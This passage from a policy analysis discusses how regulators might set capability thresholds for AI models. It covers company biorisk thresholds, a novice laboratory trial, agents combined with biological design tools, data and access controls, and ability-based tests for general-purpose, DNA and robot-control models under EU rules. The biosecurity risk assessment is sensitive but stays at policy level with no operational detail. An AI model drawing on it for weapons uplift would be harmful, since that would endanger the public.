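The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. RAND is therefore developing an observatory that would search for new tools automatically, make a first assessment with the help of a language model and pass the most worrying ones to experts. The index is meant to show which tools deserve closer testing, and it can't replace those tests.

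### Thresholds at AI companies

The large AI companies use absolute thresholds for biology. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Both companies also have thresholds for more advanced threats. BlueDot Impact collects the companies' 2025 decisions on these thresholds, and Anthropic published a newer decision in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

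| Threshold | What the model would make possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice causes severe biological harm | GPT-5, August 2025: treated as High without definitive evidence |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | People with basic technical training make and use such weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025: could not rule it out |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | A second-tier state weapons programme reaches first-tier standards | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: ruled out, but less clearly than Anthropic wanted |
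| Anthropic, CB-2 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026: judged not reached |

Anthropic currently has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give considerable help to well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below CB-2. The threshold's wording doesn't define how much help with new weapons is enough, so the company had to make that judgment itself.

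In three of the four decisions, the company was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards when they couldn't rule out the danger. According to the October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, ASL-3 requires better protection against theft of the model and restrictions on uses related to weapons, and OpenAI's High level requires similar measures before release. A regulator could adopt the same approach, but it would need to state how much doubt is enough to trigger the stronger requirements. Otherwise a cautious company would take on extra duties that a careless one avoided by testing less thoroughly.

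None of these thresholds mentions a modality. If a company built a protein model that helped someone make a novel weapon, CB-2 would fit it as well as it fits a chatbot. But the thresholds for novices fit chatbots much better, because a novice can ask a chatbot to explain a failed experiment but may not know how to use the string of letters that a sequence model returns. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lowering the skill an attacker needs. A regulator that copied only the novice threshold would therefore overlook the main concern about models such as Evo 2.

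Company thresholds also bind only the companies that adopt them. Many biological models come from university groups, which have no such safety policies and have strong reasons to publish their code and weights. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed a voluntary commitment to assess models for safety before release. But Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed it, note that the commitment doesn't define which abilities are dangerous. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, the large AI companies have at least begun to address misuse, unlike many developers of biological models.

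Some of the 97% of tools without safeguards hardly need any, such as a program that classifies harmless bacteria. The figure is more worrying alongside the eight open tools in the index's top group. A university that released such a tool would not break any company's policy, and since Executive Order 14110 ended, it would have no federal duty to report the model.

### The laboratory trial with novices

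Researchers can test the claim in a threshold about novices. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) did so in a randomised trial with 153 participants, who attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. Of those with this help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

With 153 people, those percentages correspond to four out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the result noticeably. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the group without language models to about 6 points in favour of the group with them. The models may therefore have made no difference, or may have nearly doubled the share of people who finished.

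Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Completing the whole sequence is also a strict test, because someone who fails at the end counts the same as someone who fails at the first step.

The trial is still the best evidence on this question, because it measured what people did in a laboratory rather than how well a model answered questions. More than nine in ten participants failed even with help from language models, so the models of the time probably did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. This result fits OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence for GPT-5, and it suggests that test scores can exaggerate practical danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on wider evidence and is less reassuring. It cites controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI gives substantially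 more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though it calls for larger studies.

The participants used models from mid-2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. The result also can't be applied to people who already have laboratory skills, whom a model might help in different ways. It provides no evidence about sequence models. If Evo 2 helped an experienced virologist design something that evolution had never produced, a trial with novices would not detect it.

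*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) raises a broader doubt about judging danger from a model's abilities. It found no known case of someone using an AI biological tool to cause real harm. It argues that researchers should study the whole chain from a design to its production and release, and compare what people can do with a model to what they could already do without it. This is good advice for setting thresholds, since an ability matters less if the next step is still out of reach. But the absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety when the tools are new and few people want to carry out an attack. The other steps may also become easier while a downloaded model remains in circulation.

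### Language models combined with biological tools

A threshold for individual models can fail when a dangerous ability comes from combining them. For example, a language model may interpret a user's request well but be poor at designing proteins, while a protein model may design them well but require an expert to run it. Connecting the two could let a novice use expert software, even though neither model would be above the threshold alone.

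Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents based on language models can manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They recommend testing whether agents can also produce designs, which their result does not show. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, says he expects people to send biological questions to agents, which will use a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

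Evaluators have been slow to include such combinations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of leading AI models, says that biological foundation models and language models connected to biological tools could significantly help an attacker. It leaves both out because they had no standard benchmarks. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, has since developed ABLE, a set of tests of how language models use biological models, according to Tessa and Anemone (2025) in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, a newsletter on biological risks.

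Testing every combination of language model and tool would be impractical. Twenty language models and the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index would make 1,140 pairs, and connecting two tools to the same agent would add more combinations. A regulator could instead test each new language model with one standard set of tools, and each new tool with one reference agent, which would take 77 tests. This would miss some pairs that work unusually well together, but it would show whether a new model makes existing tools easier to misuse.

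The results for old tools would need regular updates. A protein model that only experts could operate in 2024 may become usable by a beginner once a better agent appears, even if the protein model is unchanged. Its developer can't reasonably be responsible for every later agent. The company behind the agent is better placed to act, because it can monitor requests and refuse to run certain tools. This works only while the most capable agents stay on company servers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which measures how well models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, found the strongest protections in a handful of models whose weights are not public.

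Only some of the field's tools matter here. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, concentrates on tools that contribute substantially to biological design, engineering or the planning of experiments, and gives less attention to many tools for analysis and defence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly rates data analysis as low risk and agents that carry out laboratory work as high risk, because the risk grows with an agent's autonomy rather than with the sophistication of any one result.

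### When the test itself is dangerous

The most direct way to find out whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen would be to make and test one of its designs, but this could cause the accident the threshold was supposed to prevent. Even a test run entirely on a computer may produce a harmful sequence, which someone could steal or publish.

Pannu and colleagues describe one solution, which the US government calls "peaceful proxy" evaluations and has asked researchers to develop. A proxy is a harmless task that requires the same ability as the harmful one. For instance, researchers might test whether a model can change a property of a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one.

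The proxy has to predict the harmful ability well. Evo 2 succeeds with viruses that infect only bacteria but fails with human viruses, which its developers left out of the training data. A test on bacterial viruses, though a seemingly sensible proxy for designing viruses in general, would have made the model look more dangerous than it was. Such a false alarm is less serious than a missed danger, but it would also give developers no reward for removing hazardous data.

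Computer tests such as ProteinGym compare a model's predictions with existing measurements, so researchers can check the predictions without making anything new. This works for predictions about mutations but not for new designs, whose effects nobody has measured.

Publishing the details of a test can also be hazardous, because an attacker may learn from the questions what to look for. Some companies keep their biological tests secret for this reason. Pannu and colleagues suggest a private, secure system for developers and governments to share them. For a legal threshold, the regulator could publish the abilities it tests for and the general method, but keep the test items confidential and run the tests itself. A small university group would then not need its own biosecurity experts. However, it would be less certain in advance whether its model would meet the threshold than under a public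 formula, and it would need some way to appeal.

### Acting before a model exists

Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained, which is why Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter. Compute is a less reliable filter for biological models. GovAI calls it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for the capability and risk of biological tools, and Zakaria notes that developers can build many of them with modest compute and open data. Counting the compute spent on biological data would still identify large generative models. For small models, a regulator could instead ask about the purpose and training data. Developers usually know before training whether a tool is meant to predict the properties of pathogens, so they could answer that question easily.

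Controlling the data is another way to act early. It would affect small models as much as large ones, and would work even if the developer never planned to test for misuse. The large sequence databases are already public, and nobody can withdraw the copies. But Pannu and colleagues identify a shortage of functional data, which records what a sequence does, as one of the main limits on progress. Laboratories have yet to produce much of this data. NTI recommends a written framework for managed access to newly generated data. Researchers would presumably have to meet certain conditions before using the most sensitive sets.

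Excluding data from a model's training offers much less protection if others can add the data later. The 2024 version of Pannu and colleagues' paper describes a genome model whose developers had excluded data on viruses that infect animals and plants. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the open model on data from such viruses. Controlled access to the data would have made this harder.

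A developer can also control access to the finished model. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, its system for designing proteins, to selected researchers. A company or university that runs a model on its own server can check users' identities, limit sensitive functions to people with a legitimate need and screen requests. NTI has developed a method for screening the inputs to protein design tools. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, has begun working with the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio on managed access to dual-use biological models.

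These controls hinder some scientific research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan with nine measures, one of which would protect biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. Researchers in poorer countries or at little-known institutions may struggle to prove that they are legitimate, and other scientists can't fully check a result if they can't use the model that produced it. Limiting the controls to models that fail a capability test would reduce the harm to research. Such a test could also identify a harmless model that a compute threshold would restrict for its size alone.

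Access control comes too late for tools that anyone can already download, including the eight in the index's top group. A government can still pay for better testing of what these tools can do and pass the findings to the companies that screen DNA orders. It can also ask the developers to restrict the next version, which matters if that version is substantially better than the one already available.

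## Models with unusual inputs and outputs

The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations to predict the weather or simulate other physical systems. This is ten times the compute in the indicative test for general-purpose models, but the Commission doesn't count the model as general-purpose because it doesn't generate language or turn text into images or video, and because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

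Both reasons lead to the same result here, so the example doesn't show which would take priority if they conflicted. They do conflict for a model that only transcribes speech. It meets the indicative test because it generates text, but the Commission excludes it because transcription is a narrow task. The guidelines contain no example of the opposite case, a model that can do many different things but has unlisted outputs.

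| Model trained with 10^24 operations | Wide range of tasks | Narrow range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generates language, or images or video from text | Language model: general-purpose | Speech transcription: not general-purpose |
| Has other outputs | No example | Weather prediction, chess: not general-purpose |

Under the guidelines, a model that fails the indicative test is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The reasoning about the weather model therefore doesn't apply to a model that serves many scientific purposes, and someone would have to examine what that model can do.

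Microsoft's Aurora, a real model of this kind, can forecast the weather, air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Its developers trained it on 32 A100 chips for about two and a half weeks, or roughly 7.5 × 10^21 operations if the chips ran at half their peak speed. The model in the Commission's example used over a hundred times as many operations.

A meteorologist might count Aurora's forecasts as four distinct tasks, because different specialists usually do them, but they could also be seen as one task, predicting how a map of numbers will change. Aurora also needed further training for individual tasks, so it seems better to regard the model as narrow. That would be much harder to defend for a model that could also simulate the air around a wing, the heat in a battery and the movement of a protein without further training.

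### Testing abilities instead of counting tasks

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study in the JRC series, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) test a model's cognitive abilities to try to avoid arguments about what counts as a distinct task. The study concerns whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it has high-impact capabilities.

They start from 14 abilities that earlier researchers derived partly from human psychology, and pick the four they consider most relevant:

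- attention and search (finding the relevant items in a stream of information)
- comprehension and compositional expression (understanding meaning and expressing ideas)
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction (generalising from examples or instructions)
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They acknowledge that other selections could be defensible. Sensorimotor interaction, the ability to sense and move in the physical world, is one of the ten they leave out, because many demanding mental tasks don't need it.

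They recommend measuring the four abilities with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for rating how much of each ability a question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. On the conceptualisation scale, recalling that three times three is nine is level 0, and continuing the sequence a, c, e, g is level 1. Designing a new electronic instrument after studying blueprints of synthesisers and amplifiers is level 5 or above.

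GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people agreed on levels for a sample of questions, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those levels at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at each of four levels of quantitative reasoning:

| Demand level | Correct answers out of 100 |
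|---|---|
| 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 |

An S-shaped curve fits these results well:

expected success = 1 / (1 + e^(1.3 × (demand − 3.7)))

The curve passes through 50% at a demand of 3.7, so the model's ability is 3.7. Its average score on the 400 questions is 54%. If the test had 300 more questions at level 5 and the model again got 15% of them right, the average would drop to 37%, but the ability would stay at 3.7.

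A model may also fail a question because it lacks some other ability, so before fitting the curve, Zhou and colleagues leave out every question that is more demanding on another scale. For example, a problem at level 3 for quantitative reasoning and level 5 for chemistry knowledge wouldn't count towards level 3 of quantitative reasoning.

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands also helps explain failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, and improving the other three abilities wouldn't help.

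The calculation uses only one model's results, whereas the weights and zero point in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula depend on which other models are in the table. This independence is an advantage for a new kind of model, which may have no others to be compared with.

### Where the general-purpose line would fall

Burden and colleagues combine the abilities either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a minimum level. The two methods can give different results. A model with abilities of 4.2, 4.4, 3.9 and 3.7 averages 4.05, so it passes an average threshold of 4.0 but fails a rule that requires three of the four abilities to reach 4.0.

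They leave the final threshold to the authorities but suggest that 4.0 captures the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and name GPT-4o as an example. Their own table gives GPT-4o an average of only 3.90:

| Model | Average ability | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
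| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

With a threshold of 4.0, Llama 3.1 405B would not count as general-purpose, although it was trained with over 300 times the compute in the Commission's indicative test. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of a larger reasoning model would qualify. This makes 4.0 hard to defend as a minimum for generality. A threshold near 3.5 better fits the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose", at least for these models.

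Burden and colleagues also propose linking the levels to human performance, so that one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Finding one person who could answer a level 5 question might require testing about 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues would estimate the top of the scale from results at lower levels. The results also depend on who takes the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to correct for this by using a language model to estimate, from the results of the people tested, how the world population would perform.

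The model scores in the table don't use this human scale yet. If they did, a model at the 4.0 threshold would have an even chance of answering questions that one person in 10,000 can answer, which is a much higher standard than "competently" usually implies.

The method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether language models such as GPT-4o would succeed at unfamiliar tasks, according to Microsoft's research page *ADeLe*. But its current rubrics cover only text, and Microsoft says the method could be extended to multimodal and robotic systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which uses the same kind of annotation, warns that its mostly text-based tests under-represent multimodal perception, long-term planning and interactive tool use.

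### What these rules would mean for a DNA model

Burden and colleagues want evaluators to adapt each test to a model's inputs and outputs. For example, an evaluator could give a chatbot a common-sense question in writing and read the same question aloud to a voice assistant. A model that handles several modalities needs to show competence in only one, so a chatbot that draws badly can still demonstrate its reasoning in text.

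Some outputs are too limited to show competence. A model that emits a single bit can answer yes or no, but it can't set out an argument. Evaluators should also avoid testing a model on data it was never built to read. Computers store both text and sound as binary code, but a text model would almost certainly fail to understand the code of an audio recording, and evaluators would learn nothing about its reasoning from that failure.

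A DNA model's output can hold enough information to express a short argument, even if the model can't make one. Each nucleotide is one of four options and can therefore carry two bits, so a sequence of 1,000 nucleotides can carry 2,000 bits.

The more serious obstacle is a rule that excludes models that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks. Burden and colleagues accept spoken instructions or a few worked examples, but Evo 2 reads nothing but DNA, so an evaluator would have to write the examples as a sequence:

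ACCA GTTG TCCT AG

Each complete group consists of two letters followed by the same two in reverse. A model that continued with GA would have picked up the pattern from the examples, which takes a little abstraction. But biologists don't use DNA models for puzzles like this, and a model could fail all of them and still be excellent at judging mutations.

Scientific output also scores low on the rubrics. On the scale for verbal expression, predicting which chemicals will react to form a given molecule is only level 1, because the answer, though hard to find, is simple to express. A generated genome might get a similarly low rating, even if it were 600,000 letters long. Such a rating is fair as a measure of expression, but it leaves out most of what a DNA model is good at.

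Evo 2 would therefore almost certainly not count as general-purpose under this framework. The case for ESM3 is slightly stronger because users can specify a protein's function with keywords. A chatbot trained on both text and biological sequences would qualify on its text ability alone.

That is a sensible result if the aim is to identify general intelligence. But a regulator using the framework under EU law would exclude a pure sequence model from the general-purpose category before considering what harm it could do. Any rule about dangerous biological capabilities would have to cover models outside that category too.

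### A threshold for robot control

A regulator might want a high-impact threshold for models that turn camera images into movements. OpenVLA, a robot-control model released in 2024, is a useful example because its developers published the details. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as to put a cup on a plate, and returns seven numbers that set how a robot arm moves and turns and what its gripper does. It repeats this several times a second.

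The Commission's indicative test does not include robot movements among its outputs. OpenVLA's training compute would also be a poor guide to its skill with robots, because about seven-eighths of it went into learning text. The developers built OpenVLA from Llama 2 7B, a language model whose training took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The robot training took 64 A100 chips two weeks, or roughly 1.2 × 10^22 operations, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed.

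This way of building robot models also affects who is responsible for them. A company that adapts a general-purpose language model normally becomes a new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. If the company kept the same proportions, the extra training would use only a seventh. DLA Piper, a law firm, points out that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's capabilities well below that threshold. Turning a language model into one that moves a robot arm would be an extreme example.

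The regulator would first need comparable models. Robots have different bodies, and a model trained for one arm may not work on another without further training. Developers also divide the work differently. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in 2025, pairs a model that plans with one that moves the robot, while OpenVLA is a single model. The regulator could compare complete systems on the same robot, but the result wouldn't show which model was responsible.

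Comparisons are possible when developers cooperate. In its developers' tests on 29 tasks, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of Google's RT-2-X, although OpenVLA had about an eighth as many parameters. But a comparison between a few models on chosen robots is much narrower than the table that Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula requires.

Choosing tests is also difficult. LIBERO is a widely used set of tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects. By early 2025, an improved version of OpenVLA already succeeded in about 97% of trials on its main tasks, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Success in simulation is also weak evidence that a model will work in a real kitchen, where the lighting changes and objects slip.

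Tests with real robots are more convincing but slow. If one model succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, an evaluator needs about 290 trials with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes each, including putting the objects back, the trials take about 24 hours of robot time per model for a single task.

RoboArena, a project that several universities started in 2025, shares the burden among evaluators at different sites, who run two models on the same type of robot arm and record which does better. Like the preference ratings for image generators, the results only rank the models.

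A human baseline would be the worst fit. Perhaps nine in ten people can fold a shirt. On Burden and colleagues' human scale, this puts shirt-folding at level 0.05, and a task that only half of people could do would be at level 0.3. Nearly all household tasks would fall within this small range, although some are much harder for robots than others. The rubric for verbal comprehension doesn't help either, since it places twisting the lid off a container at level 0. A fairer baseline would be a person who steers the same robot remotely, using its cameras and gripper.

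*Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) gives human baselines for perception and planning skills that robots need. On three tests of pointing to things in images, people scored between 92% and 95.5%, while GPT-5 scored between 55% and 70%. On two tests of planning, people scored 87.5% and 92%, while GPT-5 scored about 60%. The multimodal language models tested didn't control a robot, so the results can't show whether a model that correctly points to an object can also pick it up.

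A regulator could easily pick OpenVLA as the reference model, since anyone can download and rerun it. But the regulator would need to specify the robot hardware as carefully as the tests, because a different camera position or a worn gripper could change the success rate even if the model stayed the same. It would probably also need to maintain its own robots.

Linking the score to harm is the step that fails most clearly. A clumsy model controlling a powerful industrial arm may be more dangerous to people nearby than a skilled model controlling a weak one, so the risk of accidents depends heavily on the machine. Skill matters more for deliberate misuse, but only skill at certain tasks. A robot that reliably carried out hazardous laboratory work would be a concern even if it couldn't fold a shirt. An average over household tasks would therefore be a bad basis for a high-impact threshold,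 however carefully researchers measured it.

### When the best model is the only one

If a model has high-impact capabilities whenever it matches the "most advanced" models of its own modality, the first general-purpose model of a new modality qualifies automatically, however weak it is. The early text-to-video models of 2022 produced short, blurry clips, but their developers would have been among the leaders in video generation and would have had the same duties as the company with the best chatbot.

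A combined benchmark score can't solve this. With only one model in the table, the scores have no spread, so the formula for language models would divide by zero. With two models, the standardised scores on each test are always +1 and −1, so a lead of 31% to 30% would look the same as a lead of 90% to 10%.

The problem can also arise in an established field if someone defines a modality narrowly enough. For example, a developer might have the only model that generates infrared video. Burden and colleagues mention smell as a possible future modality, and a model that recognised 30% of common smells might be the best in the world for a time. That model would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose, which limits the problem under EU law but not under a law that also sets thresholds for specialised models.

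One solution is to require a minimum absolute ability as well as a leading position. For video, a regulator could require that people mistake at least a quarter of a model's clips for real footage. This would have excluded the models of 2022. ADeLe's levels could provide a more general minimum, because they don't depend on how good other models are. A regulator could require, say, level 3 in reasoning from a model of any modality, if someone had adapted the tests.

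A general minimum of this kind would be easy to apply to a model that can be given reasoning problems, but useless for OpenVLA or Evo 2, because the four recommended scales don't measure their most important skills. For such models, the minimum would have to describe a specific consequence, such as completing a hazardous laboratory procedure without help. It would then serve largely the same purpose as a dangerous-capability threshold, and whether a model was the best in its modality would matter much less.

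Comparing a new modality with the nearest established one works when the new modality mainly extends the old one. For example, a regulator could have applied the standards for image generators to individual frames from the first video generators, which were blurry and would have scored badly. This comparison would miss faults in motion, but a model that produces poor frames is unlikely to produce convincing video.

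It isn't obvious which other kind of model a robot-control model most resembles. It might be closest to a multimodal language model because both interpret images and instructions, to a driving system because both control a machine, or to a video generator because both have to predict what happens next. Each comparison could give a different answer. Comparing it with a multimodal language model would also leave out movement, the main purpose of a robot model. Even the skills they share don't always improve with model size. In the pointing tests, InternVL3-8B scored 42% to 53%, while the larger InternVL3-14B scored 28% to 38%.

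The Commission could instead decide case by case, using its power to designate models under Annex XIII. This wouldn't require a ranking or a finished benchmark. The Commission could consider how many people use a new model, what experts think it can do, and whether it adds to what existing models make possible. DLA Piper notes that the Commission has a lot of freedom in making these decisions.

That freedom makes the result hard for developers to predict. The Commission also can't designate a model it doesn't know about, and it might find out about one only after its release.

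For a general-purpose model of a new modality, case-by-case designation still looks like the best starting point, because neither of the other solutions works until suitable tests exist. A short notice from developers before release would partly solve the timing problem. The Commission could then set a minimum ability once there were results from the same tests for enough comparable models, and compare modalities only when they are closely related, such as images and video.
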